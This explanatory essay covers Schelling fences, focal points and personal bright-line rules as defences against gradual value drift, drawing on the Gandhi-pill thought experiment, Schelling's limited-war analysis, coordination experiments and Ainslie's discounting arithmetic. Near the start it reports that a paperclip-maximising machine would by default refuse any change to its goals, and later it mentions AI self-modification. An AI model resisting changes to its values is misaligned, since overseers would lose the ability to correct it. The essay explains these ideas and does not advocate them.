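# Schelling fences and bright-line personal rules as defenses against gradual value change

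## What is a Schelling fence, and what problem does it answer?

A Schelling fence is a limit that a person or group sets in advance on a slippery slope and refuses to cross, even though the next step beyond it would do little harm by itself. The name comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied focal points, also called Schelling points. A focal point is an option that people converge on without any agreement, because it stands out and each person expects the others to pick it. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander applied the idea to slippery slopes in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), an essay for the online forum LessWrong. The goal-tracking service Beeminder later reprinted the essay as *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope* and credited it as the source of the term.

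Alexander's main example starts from a thought experiment already familiar on that forum. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, and he refuses, even for a million dollars. *Preference stability*, a reference page on LessWrong, explains that Gandhi judges the pill by what he wants now, foresees that he would murder people if he wanted to, and regards more murders as bad. The reasoning doesn't depend on his being a saint, or even human. The page applies it to an imagined machine that cares only about making paperclips. By default, the machine would turn down any change that stopped it wanting paperclips, because it would then make fewer of them. However, the agent has to understand which changes to itself lead to which results, and a less capable one might not.

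This defence fails against Alexander's other pill because the pill is weak. It lowers Gandhi's reluctance to kill by 1% (one point out of a hundred, say), and it too comes with a million dollars. At 99, Gandhi is very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives through a charity, so he takes the pill. He then gets the same offer again and again.

Suppose, with Alexander, that 95 is the lowest level at which the original Gandhi can be absolutely sure of still acting on his pacifism. By his own values, he should then take five pills, because each one brings another million dollars for charity without changing how he acts. From the sixth pill on, he would be risking other people's lives, because his weakened aversion to killing might no longer stop him. Refusing every pill would also be safe, but it would give up five million dollars for charity, and his behavior would be the same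 either way.

The problem is that the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95, and he weighs the offer with the values he has at that moment. He still doesn't want to be a murderer, but he minds a drop to 90 less than the first Gandhi would have. Alexander adds the general principle that each Gandhi is comfortable with versions of himself up to five points more murderous, and no more. So the man at 95 goes on to 90, the man at 90 goes on to 85, and after a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left. Taken strictly, the principle moves the limit even sooner. After one pill Gandhi is at 99 and content with 94, so the acceptable stopping place is always five pills away. He never misjudges anything by the values he holds at the time.

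Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set the limit before he takes any pills. Gandhi could swear an oath to take five pills and stop. If he doubted his own virtue, he could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The oath relies on Gandhi to honour it, whereas the arrangement with the friend gives him a reason to refuse the sixth pill even if he no longer cares about oaths. Alexander admits that the Gandhi at 95 will be "itching to try" the same strategy with a boundary of his own at 90, so the later Gandhi needs some reason to keep the old oath rather than swear a new one. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, a 2018 post that draws on the essay, uses the term "Schelling shift" for this kind of movement, in which an agent changes itself without foreseeing that the change will make its next version more willing to go further.

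### Three kinds of slope

The pills are one of three slopes in the essay, and the word "fence" covers a somewhat different job on each.

Another example is an evening spent playing the computer game *Civilization*. Alexander has work the next day and wants to be asleep by midnight. At midnight, though, he is subject to hyperbolic discounting, which means valuing a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. He cares a lot about the next ten minutes of play, but 12:20 matters hardly more to him than the next morning, so losing ten minutes of sleep seems trivial. He decides to play until 12:10 and then stop. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. His remedy is to choose midnight as his limit early in the evening, because it is a round number. At midnight he can then see his choice as stopping or probably playing all night, since no later stopping time stands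 out as much. Setting a limit is harder for someone who first thinks about it at 12:01. Alexander suggests that 12:10 would be a poor choice then and that "as soon as I finish this turn" might work better.

Midnight works because it stands out, but nothing singles out five pills. The number comes from Gandhi's private estimate of his own reliability, and four or six would look much the same to anyone else, including a later Gandhi. The oath or the friend has to fix the limit in the pill example, as roundness fixes the choice in the game. The pill example is therefore the weaker illustration of a focal point, though it is the one people remember.

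For the remaining slope, Alexander imagines a country where 49% of the people are atheists who hate religion and the other 51% belong to fifty-one small faiths of 1% each. You are a Zoroastrian. The government proposes to ban the Taoists, whom you have never liked, and you go along with it. You also go along with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The faiths together had outnumbered the atheists by 51 to 49, but without those three the count is 48 to 49, so the atheists can ban you as well. This happens without any change in your own wishes, because each ban reduces the number of people left to resist.

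The fence here is a pact among the faiths to defend one another. Fifty-one religions could agree on it at a congress, but billions of people with their own mixtures of opinions can't, so in Alexander's view they fall back on the focal point of defending everyone's right to speak without first asking who deserves it. He uses this to explain why someone might oppose a ban on Holocaust denial while despising the deniers. As a counterexample, he notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years and, as he saw it in 2012, nobody much minded. He supposes that either tradition has made the exception a focal point of its own, or the exception is so obvious that no other group feels threatened.

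Alexander also sets aside the case of a people that lets its government monitor every call and every public place, and may later be unable to organise against a coup. He doubts that this is a slippery slope, since the people have simply lost a useful tool against tyranny. Yet it fits his own summary, that slopes exist wherever a policy affects not only the world directly but also people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. The pills reduce willingness, while the bans and the surveillance reduce ability.

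### Whether the old preference comes back

Alexander calls the game and the pills "pretty much the same process", with time and his own discounting taking the place of the pill. He is right about any single step, because the person choosing at 12:10, like the Gandhi choosing at 95, sees the next step as minor and the limit as negotiable. Over a longer period, though, the player's original preference returns and Gandhi's does not, and many of the arguments for and against fences depend on which case applies.

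The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes temporary changes in preference in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). In her example, she can stream zero, one, or two episodes of a TV show during a coffee break, and her ranking of these outcomes changes as the break goes on.

| Moment | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | one episode | none | two |
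| After the first episode | two episodes | one | none |
| After the second episode | one episode | none | two |

The last row repeats the first. Thoma also points out that someone who foresees the middle row and cannot resist it will watch nothing at all, although at every moment she would rather watch one episode than none. Gandhi is in the same position if he turns down the first pill because he can see the hundredth coming. A dependable limit would help both of them. But if Gandhi's rankings were written out in the same way, no row would ever repeat. At 100 he most wants to stop at 95, at 95 he most wants to stop at 90, and so on down.

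Schelling himself worked on changes of preference that come and go. His lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describe people who behave as if two selves took turns in command, though he declined to say that there really are two. He would ask for a hotel room without a television, and even pay extra for it, because he knew he would want to watch the late movie. "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences," he said. He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. A man can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night without wanting, in either mood, to be rid of the other, but a smoker who wants to quit wants his other self never to have a cigarette again. When such a person asks a friend for help in advance, Schelling thought, the friend usually sides with the earlier, sober self, to whom the friend will have to explain himself tomorrow.

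The player who set the midnight limit will agree with it again at breakfast, regret breaking it, and perhaps set it more carefully the next evening. Gandhi at 60 has no such regret to learn from, and a friend who holds him to his oath will be opposing the only Gandhi there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) draws the same distinction. It discusses people like the woman who always means to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence. Her wish to save lasts throughout, so her spending can count as a failure by her own standards. The entry leaves aside people so transformed that they have no lasting concerns by which to judge their choices, and grants that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for them.

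Derek Parfit describes a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Parfit and the Russians* also discusses it. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise that she will hold him to it. Like the more cautious Gandhi, he gives someone else control of the limit because he doesn't expect to want it later.

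### Lines, standards and small edits

The two cases can overlap in ordinary life. *Precommitments* (2026), another LessWrong essay, describes two women who both object to paying for factory farming and both like the taste of meat. Mary judges each meal on its merits. At a restaurant, she would need to know who supplies the meat, how the suppliers treat their animals, how much of her money reaches them and whether her order will change what the restaurant buys. Her friend then offers her the rest of his steak. Jane eats no animal products. According to the essay, each exception Mary allows herself is a precedent for the next, until her attachment to the value wears away and she eats meat in situations she would once have ruled out. A series of temptations has then led to a lasting change in her values. Mary and Jane are fictional, and the essay gives no data on whether people like Mary really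 do lose their values faster. The essay does show a drawback of Jane's rule, since she must turn down even the leftover steak, which by her own reasoning might do no harm.

Mary follows a standard, a norm whose content is settled case by case, such as "drive reasonably". Jane follows a bright-line rule. A bright line is a boundary so distinct that everyone, including the person it binds, can tell whether someone has crossed it. Jane's rule is also a personal rule, which a person sets for herself and keeps without outside enforcement. Gandhi's oath would be a personal rule too, but his arrangement with the friend would not, because the friend enforces it.

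Alexander returned to hard-and-fast rules in *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and found that distinct lines are easier to draw between kinds of action than between amounts. He had little trouble with a flat rule against assassinating elected leaders. Far more people believe they can foresee a beneficial assassination than really can, so the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refuse, including the few good forecasters. He had more trouble deciding how much he would have to lose to less scrupulous bloggers before he could bend the truth. A tenth of his subscribers didn't seem enough, and he could not say what number would be.

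Value drift is change in what an agent ultimately cares about, here through many small steps. Something close to Gandhi's pill might exist for a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls such minds uploads, expected in *If Uploads Come First* that their synthetic brains could differ from one another much more than ordinary brains do. An emulation might also make a self-edit, a deliberate change to its own mind. Kaj Sotala, a writer on the future of minds, imagined a series of such edits in *Technology will destroy human nature*. The idea of permanent bliss repels you now, but on a bad day you adjust your brain to feel a little better all the time. Then the idea repels you less, and you adjust your brain a little more. This is speculation about a technology that nobody has, but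 the steps are the same as in the pill story, except that each edit is its own reward and no million dollars is needed.

An emulation might be able to edit whatever makes it keep its rules when tempted, as well as its moods and values, because all of these would be parts of the same model. If it could, would it be able to keep any fence?

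## Why do some limits hold between rivals who cannot make binding agreements?

Alexander borrowed the idea of the fence from the study of bargaining and war, where two sides may both want a limit but have nobody to enforce it. Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear arsenals and neither trusted the other's promises.

The difficulty arises even in ordinary haggling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who would accept much less. Both prefer any price in that range to no sale, so at any such price at least one of them would concede more to save the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling writes that "there is no resting place." The seller will hold firm if he expects the buyer to concede, and the buyer will concede if he expects the seller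 to hold firm, but neither has a reason to expect the other to do one rather than the other.

One solution is for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Someone could make the same kind of offer to Gandhi's friend, who holds Gandhi's valuables as a pledge that Gandhi won't take a sixth pill.

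Two sides can also settle on an outcome without a third party because the outcome is conspicuous. Schelling developed this idea by first considering people who don't disagree at all.

### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet. He knows that she will go wherever she expects him to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling gave what he called an unscientific sample of respondents puzzles of this kind, in which people won only if their answers matched.

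| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | heads | 36 of 42 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York | Grand Central Station | a majority |
| Choose a time to meet there | noon | nearly everyone |
| Write any positive number | 1 | two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

The respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why they chose the railway station. A focal point depends on who the people are and what they know about each other. It also has to be unique. When Schelling showed people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

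He then gave the players conflicting interests. Two people again name heads or tails, but now matching on heads pays player A $3 and player B $2, matching on tails pays A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch pays nothing. Heads is the worse choice for B, yet 15 of 22 Bs chose it, along with 16 of 22 As. B could see no other way to match. The conflict still made matching less likely. By Schelling's tallies, two people drawn at random from the first heads-or-tails group would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with about 58% for an A and a B from the second group.

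In another puzzle, two commanders each draw the line on a map that their troops will occupy. The troops clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Fourteen people on each side drew their line along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them matched. A road might have worked as well as the river, but the map had several and nothing to show which one to use.

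People who can talk don't need to guess like this, but Schelling thought that focal points also settled their bargaining. A negotiator who has demanded 60% and drops to 50% can hold there. If he drops to 49%, the other side will assume that he is sliding and wait for further concessions. An army that retreats to a river can make a stand there without seeming likely to retreat further. If it gives up the river, no later position will persuade the enemy that the retreat is over. The defender of a focal point may have no better argument than "If not here, where?", but in Schelling's view that can be enough to settle what each side expects of the other, because both can see that the question has no good answer.

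Such a line holds because it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party has reason to keep to it when its turn comes. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with two people who stand near an object worth, say, 99 to either of them. If only one claims it, that person gets it and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. When everybody expects the first person to claim it, the second does best by deferring, even if she cares nothing for the first person's rights. The reverse expectation would work just as well, so custom or a shared idea of justice has to settle who claims the object. Without one, the solution that treats both alike is for each to claim it 99% of the time, and on average they gain nothing.

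### When the prizes are unequal

Later experimenters tested Schelling's informal questions more rigorously, partly by separating what stands out to a person from what that person expects to stand out to others. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) developed a method for this that later researchers adopted. People first pick whatever they like from a set, then guess what somebody else picked. Comparing those answers with attempts to coordinate shows how much extra thought people put into matching someone else's choice.

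The results support Schelling best when players' interests agree. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that players often coordinated on a salient label when both stood to win the same amount. With even a tiny difference between their payoffs, the label lost much of its effect. They suggested that this happens partly because people reason only a few steps ahead. If each player expects the other to choose the option that pays the other more, each gives way by choosing that option, and their choices don't match.

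Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that when payoffs were unequal, larger stakes did not change how often people coordinated. This fits poorly with Schelling's argument that the need to agree on something would overrule a disagreement about what to agree on. If so, people with more to lose from a mismatch should coordinate more often.

A more conspicuous option seems to help players coordinate. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed 210 people a pie with one red slice and between one and ten white ones. Two players won only if they chose the same slice. In the games with a conflict of interest, the red slice paid one player more and a particular white slice paid the other more, with payoffs ranging from 10.1 against 10 to 15 against 6. The red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. Players chose it about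 20% more often in the eleven-slice pie than in the two-slice pie, whether or not their interests clashed, though they coordinated somewhat less often when they did. The extra white slices made little difference in most of the games where some outcomes were also more unequal than others.

In a further experiment, 98 people saw pies of every size. They chose the red slice more often in almost all the games, and the number of slices no longer mattered. The experimenters think that people who had learned to choose the red slice in one pie applied the idea to the others. If so, experience can create a focal point that would be missing from a single encounter.

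Schelling's point about uniqueness also has newer support. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 for matching each other's choices. When the options were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, about what chance would give. The difference was easy to see, since 92% of another group picked Shanghai when asked which item differed from the others. The presidents' fame seems to have distracted the students trying to match from the one feature that could have helped them do so. Similarly, a limit may be harder to keep when several other stopping places also stand out.

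These experiments are single encounters between strangers who choose at the same moment and learn the result later, if at all. Rival armies, by contrast, watch each other for months and can respond to what the other does. The experiments therefore cast doubt on whether a conspicuous line will settle a conflict the first time rivals face it, but they cast less doubt on a line that each side has already seen the other respect.

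### Limits in war

Schelling applied the theory mainly to limited war, in which both sides hold back some of their force because they fear an unrestrained war. He took the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War as an example. The belligerents had some earlier understandings to build on, but he regarded their agreement as largely tacit. They could have settled on many partial limits, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some of these might have been fairer. However, both sides could understand "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances, and an enemy who can only watch the other side's actions cannot tell which version it means to follow.

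Schelling saw such limits in the Korean War. Water surrounded the peninsula, a river marked its northern border, and the thirty-eighth parallel, though only a line of latitude, had become a natural place for a stalemate. In Indochina, the United States supplied the French army with equipment but sent no combat troops. Washington could show that it was sending none, but if it had sent some, it could not have shown convincingly that no more would follow.

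Nuclear weapons were the hardest case. By 1960, engineers could make some small enough to overlap in effect with heavy artillery, and some strategists concluded that a small nuclear shell was just another weapon. Schelling agreed that there was no clear physical boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons. But he pointed out that the land a hundred miles inside the Soviet border was much like the land a hundred miles outside it, and everyone still thought that crossing the border would mean something. Such a limit exists because each side expects the other to treat it as one. On this account, nuclear weapons were different because there was a tradition of treating them as different.

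Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write out a limit on nuclear weapons, as detailed as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same thing. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use, or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote simple limits of kind would match others, while those who chose a particular size or distance would match few or none.

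A limit of kind has another advantage besides being easier to guess. Suppose two sides have settled on a maximum size for their bombs, and one side drops a bomb 5% larger. The other side would have trouble justifying a drastic response, and if it lets this increase pass, it will have the same trouble with the next 5%. But using even one nuclear bomb when none had been used before is a clear break. The other side cannot let it pass without seeming to accept a new kind of war, and the attacker knows this beforehand.

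Giving up one line casts doubt on the next. Without a written agreement, each enemy learns what the other will respect only by watching what it does, so a breach is evidence about the other side's restraint in general. The breach also removes the one stopping place that both had recognised, and they may not have time to find another. Schelling expected the main inhibition against nuclear weapons to disappear with their first use, since the next war would begin with a precedent for using them. Other limits might also go, such as any restraint the two sides had shown towards each other's ships.

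Schelling advised that if the United States ever used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, it should worry less about losing the island than about the precedent it was setting. He compared the situation to a boy pulling a knife on his teacher, whose chief concern then becomes how to respond to the knife, whatever they were arguing about before. Governments could also strengthen or weaken the line between nuclear and conventional weapons in peacetime. Talks about suspending nuclear tests would mark nuclear weapons as a class apart, while using nuclear explosives to move earth for building projects would make them seem ordinary.

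### How the gas and nuclear limits have fared

In his 1980 preface, Schelling wrote that everyone could be thankful that his appendix on nuclear weapons was not out of date, since nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki. Nobody has done so since. Fear of retaliation would produce the same restraint without any tradition against using the weapons. But the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, though neither was fighting an enemy that had any. Fear of a wider war with the enemy's allies may explain part of this, but it still looks more like respect for a line than one would expect from deterrence alone.

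The limit on gas has a much worse record, and even Schelling's example needs qualifying. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops. The restraint that impressed him was between the main powers in Europe, which could all have retaliated with gas. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988. The Syrian government used sarin against areas held by its opponents in 2013 and 2017. In most of these cases, the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with.

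This pattern fits one half of Schelling's theory but is harder to reconcile with the other. If a limit rests on each side's fear of what the other will do once it is gone, one would expect it to fail against an enemy who can do little. But the breaches did not end the limit for everyone else. Most armies still don't use gas, and nearly every state has since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and also forbids making or keeping the weapons. A broken limit can apparently recover when enough other parties keep to it and turn it into a formal agreement. Schelling was writing about two rivals, with no other parties to keep the limit in place.

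The United States used tear gas widely in Vietnam and maintained that the ban on gas did not cover it. The Chemical Weapons Convention now forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it, so the line depends partly on who is using the gas and why. This rule is less simple than "no gas", but soldiers can still tell whether they are breaking it.

### From rivals to one person

Around 1980, Schelling applied the same tools to people who can't keep their own resolutions. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, he recalls seeing a film as a boy about the polar explorer Admiral Byrd, who had hardened himself against the cold by going outdoors in shirtsleeves. Schelling decided to do the same by sleeping with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision every evening, and a cold boy woke every night, cursed him, and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but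 at bedtime the warm boy decided again.

Schelling proposed treating such a person as someone managing another person, much as a parent manages a child. Many of the devices that he collected work by taking an option away:

- People put the alarm clock across the room, or keep no liquor, television or sleeping pills in the house.
- In one company dining room, staff ordered lunch by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and could eat only what they had ordered.
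- Savers accepted lower interest on a Christmas account because the bank put obstacles in the way of early withdrawals.
- Some dieters had their jaws wired shut.

Other devices make the consequences of giving in worse. Someone might tell his whole carpool that he has given up smoking, so that he will be ashamed to be seen with a cigarette.

Rules are a different kind of device because they leave the option open. Schelling explained them by drawing on his work on war. Clear lines defeat what he called "salami tactics", taking a forbidden thing one thin slice at a time. He thought zero cigarettes was easier to enforce than a ration, just as a total ban on nuclear weapons was easier to keep than a graduated one. He had tried a looser rule himself, allowing tobacco only after the evening meal. It worked well until Thanksgiving, when dinner comes in the afternoon. It also caused trouble on westward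 flights across the Atlantic, and it led him to eat token sandwiches on the way home from skiing so that he could smoke in the car.

Some of the rules Schelling describes are harder to explain. One smoker may have a cigarette whenever he likes if he gives himself three hours' notice. Knowing that he is never more than three hours from a smoke keeps him from panicking, and he almost always withdraws his notice before the time is up. Under another rule, a man may skip his morning exercise only if he also gives up watching baseball. When he wants to stay in bed, he has to believe that he will later be strict enough to turn off the game. Schelling tried this rule and found that it could work, even though he had to enforce it on himself.

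In his lectures on self-command, Schelling also explains why people can't simply bind themselves by contract. A legal promise needs someone to receive it, and that person can always release the one who made it. If I promise myself never to smoke, I can let myself off when I want a cigarette. Under American law, a weight-loss clinic could not hold a client who wanted to leave, even if the client had earlier asked it to ignore such a request. Someone who wants discipline can enlist in the army, but that binds him because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

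Schelling imagined a state that would enforce vows, perhaps by giving the police a permanent warrant to search a former smoker's house for cigarettes. He did not recommend this. He saw no reason to assume that being able to bind themselves would make people better off, since they might bind themselves to foolish things.

A conspicuous line can partly replace a contract between a person's successive selves, as it does between enemies. A smoker's successive selves can all recognise "none" as the limit without discussing it. Schelling observes that two selves who are never present together will find it hard to bargain, and that they have no internal referee to mediate. Once the smoker breaks "none" for a good reason, he faces the same problem as an enemy who has crossed a line. He has no second limit that stands out as clearly, and he has learned that he will break a limit when he has a good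 reason.

An earlier self can leave instructions for a later self, who cannot answer. Between rivals, such one-way communication can give the sender an advantage. In one variant of Schelling's map problem, a parachutist whose radio can send but not receive announces his location and stays there. His partner has to do all the walking because she needs to meet him. But a smoker in the afternoon doesn't need to coordinate with the self who made a rule against smoking that morning, and can have a cigarette without anyone's agreement.

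Personal rules also lack retaliation. An enemy can hit back when a line is crossed, but a smoker's morning self can punish the afternoon self only through arrangements made beforehand. Unlike Gandhi's first self, though, the smoker's morning self returns and can then hide the cigarettes.

Someone who smokes in the afternoon may still want something from their later selves, such as not smoking themselves to death. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built his theory of personal rules on this kind of bargaining between selves.

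## How can a personal rule bind someone when nobody enforces it?

According to Ainslie, someone who breaks a personal rule risks losing his expectation that he will keep it in future, which gives him a reason to follow the rule even if nobody will punish him. His argument starts from how people value future rewards, and readers can check most of it with simple arithmetic.

### Why preferences reverse

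Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, works with a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is what it is worth to the person now. The constant k measures impatience. Value drops steeply at first as the delay grows, then levels off, following the hyperbola that gives hyperbolic discounting its name.

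Suppose an employer offers a worker a bonus every January. She can have $500 at once or $1,000 the following January. If her discount rate k is 0.003 per day, the $1,000 is worth 1,000 / (1 + 0.003 × 365), or $477, to her, so she takes the $500. If the employer had asked her a year earlier, she would have chosen the $1,000, because it would have been worth $313 to her and the $500 only $239. Setting the two values equal shows that her preference switches 365 − 1/k days before the $500 is due, or about 32 days, even though the amounts and the year between them stay the same.

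Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting instead, in which each additional year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. If the worker discounted that way, and still valued $1,000 a year away at $477, the larger bonus would always be worth about 95% as much to her as the smaller one. She would choose the $500 even if the employer asked her ten years ahead. She would be impatient, but her preference would not change as the date approached, so she would have no use for a rule.

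People do seem to change their minds in the way the hyperbolic formula implies. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes a demonstration from the book. Ainslie asks a roomful of people to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can't cash for three years. More than half usually want the $100. When he adds six years to both dates, virtually everyone picks the $200. His formula predicts this, because with those delays the $200 is worth more for every possible value of k.

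Experimenters have found the same reversal with real money and in animals, which is stronger evidence than a show of hands about imaginary cheques. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, describes pigeons that could peck a red key for a small, quick reward or wait for a larger one. Some learned to first peck a green key whose only effect was to stop the red key from appearing.

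Ainslie acknowledges, however, that exponential curves describe the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic ones do. He thinks these people started out discounting hyperbolically and learned to be consistent, partly by following rules.

### What a bundle of choices is worth

Bundling means choosing, or seeing oneself as choosing, for a series of similar occasions at once. Suppose the worker considers this January's bonus together with the next two. The table shows what each plan is worth to her today, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

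| Plan | This January's bonus | Next January's | The one after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $500 every time | $500 | $239 | $157 | $895 |
| Wait for $1,000 every time | $477 | $313 | $233 | $1,024 |
| Take $500 today, then wait | $500 | $313 | $233 | $1,047 |

Waiting every time is worth $1,024 to her, compared with $895 for taking the quick money every time. For this January's bonus alone, taking the $500 is still worth $23 more than waiting. But for the next two bonuses, waiting is worth $75 and $77 more, because even the smaller sum is a long way off. Together, those gains easily outweigh the $23.

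Exponential discounting gives no such gain. With the same starting value of $477, three larger bonuses are worth $814 and three smaller ones $853. The larger bonuses are again worth 95% as much as the smaller ones, and the ratio would be the same for thirty bonuses.

Ainslie attributes the difference to the tails of the exponential and hyperbolic discount curves. In his example, a reward of 10 units is worth 1 unit at a delay of 10 under either curve. Adding three more such rewards at intervals of 10 raises the total to 1.11 under the exponential curve and 2.15 under the hyperbolic one. With ten rewards in all, the exponential total is still 1.11, while the hyperbolic total is 3.08.

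Many economists prefer a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which marks down everything that isn't immediate by one fixed factor and otherwise discounts exponentially. If that factor is a half and the worker also discounts by about 4.5% a year, a single $1,000 a year away is again worth $477. Yet three of them are worth $1,368 to her, against $967 for the smaller bonuses. Bundling can therefore help even when discounting isn't truly hyperbolic. Ainslie grants this, but he objects that the model assumes someone who already cares about distant money almost as a banker would. In his view, people are born with steep discount curves, and that kind of patience is one of the things that rules produce. The worker's rule would help her on either account.

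### "Just this once"

The difficulty is in the last row of the table, where taking $500 today and waiting in later years is worth $1,047, or $23 more than following the rule. The $500 also won by $23 when the worker considered it alone, so bundling by itself has not helped her. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expected procrastinators to reason this way. Someone who asks herself "If not now, when?" can usually reply, as Ainslie puts it, "next week, when conditions will be different." If the worker makes the same plan again in each of the next two Januaries, she will have taken $500 three times, which is the worst of the three plans.

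But the $1,047 depends on the assumption that her later choices are settled, whatever she does today. She has reason to doubt that, because her best evidence about what she will do next January is what she does now, when she faces the same offer.

Let p be the chance that she will lapse at each later choice if she keeps the rule today, and q the chance if she lapses today. A lapse is a breach of one's own personal rule. The two later bonuses are worth $547 to her now if she waits both times and $395 if she takes the quick money both times, a difference of about $151. So the two options come to:

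- keep the rule today: 477 + 547 − 151p
- lapse today: 500 + 547 − 151q

Keeping the rule is worth more only when 151(q − p) is greater than 23, so the rule holds only if she believes that a lapse today would raise her chance of lapsing later by more than about 15 percentage points.

This is why Ainslie says she must see the present choice as a test case. If it is only one bonus among many, giving in is worth $23. If it shows what she will do with the rest, giving in today also risks part of their value. In this process, which he calls recursive self-prediction, she reads her present choice as evidence of her future choices, and that reading affects the present choice.

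The 15-point figure is specific to this example. With only one later bonus at stake it is 30 points, and with nine it is between 4 and 5, so a rule about something that comes up often is easier to defend. A strong enough temptation can still defeat such a rule. If the employer offered $600 this year and went back to $500 afterwards, then to refuse it she would have to believe that taking it would raise her chance of later lapses by 81 points.

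Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, make the same point with a story about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells him that he is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever he does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel says instead that he will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. In both cases q equals p, and he smokes. Only a person who is unsure of his future has a reason to abstain. Since today's cigarette can't alter a future that is already fixed, it must matter as evidence of what that future will be.

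The story is persuasive, but it shows only what readers think the smoker would do. It also leaves out the harm of a single cigarette, which some people might consider reason enough to refuse it.

### Bargaining with selves who can't hit back

Ainslie calls the relationship between a person's successive states of mind intertemporal bargaining. These states share some goals, such as staying sober in the long run, but conflict over choices such as whether to drink tonight. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that defecting would lead the other to stop cooperating.

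A later self, unlike a rival, can't retaliate, which weakens the comparison between them. Ainslie accepts this but replies that a personal rule doesn't need retaliation. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink finds it harder to believe that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason not to get drunk now. She can foresee this loss before she drinks, so it can deter her as a punishment would.

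He has illustrated the point with a game in which the people in a room take turns. Each can take a dollar for herself or add ten cents to everybody's total, including her own. Nobody can punish a player whose turn is over, so adding the ten cents is worthwhile only if she expects enough later players to do the same. Her choice may also affect what they expect of one another.

The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a further worry, which Scott-Kakures thought was still pressing after Ainslie's book. If I abstained yesterday, that may be evidence that I will abstain today, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to abstain. Someone who reasons from it seems to be predicting her behavior when she should be deciding what to do. Ainslie can answer that the prediction is itself at stake in her decision. Yesterday's abstention is not a reason by itself, but it has made her future sobriety believable,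 and a drink today would make it less so. This explains why people keep their rules. Whether it also makes keeping them rational is a separate question, which philosophers have addressed with theories of resolution.

The bargain depends on the goals that successive selves share. The worker still wants the later bonuses when she is tempted, so the risk of losing them can sway her. Each pill gives Gandhi less reason to keep to his limit, so Ainslie's account fits the player who stays up too late much better than it fits Gandhi.

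### Why "never" is easier to keep than "two drinks a day"

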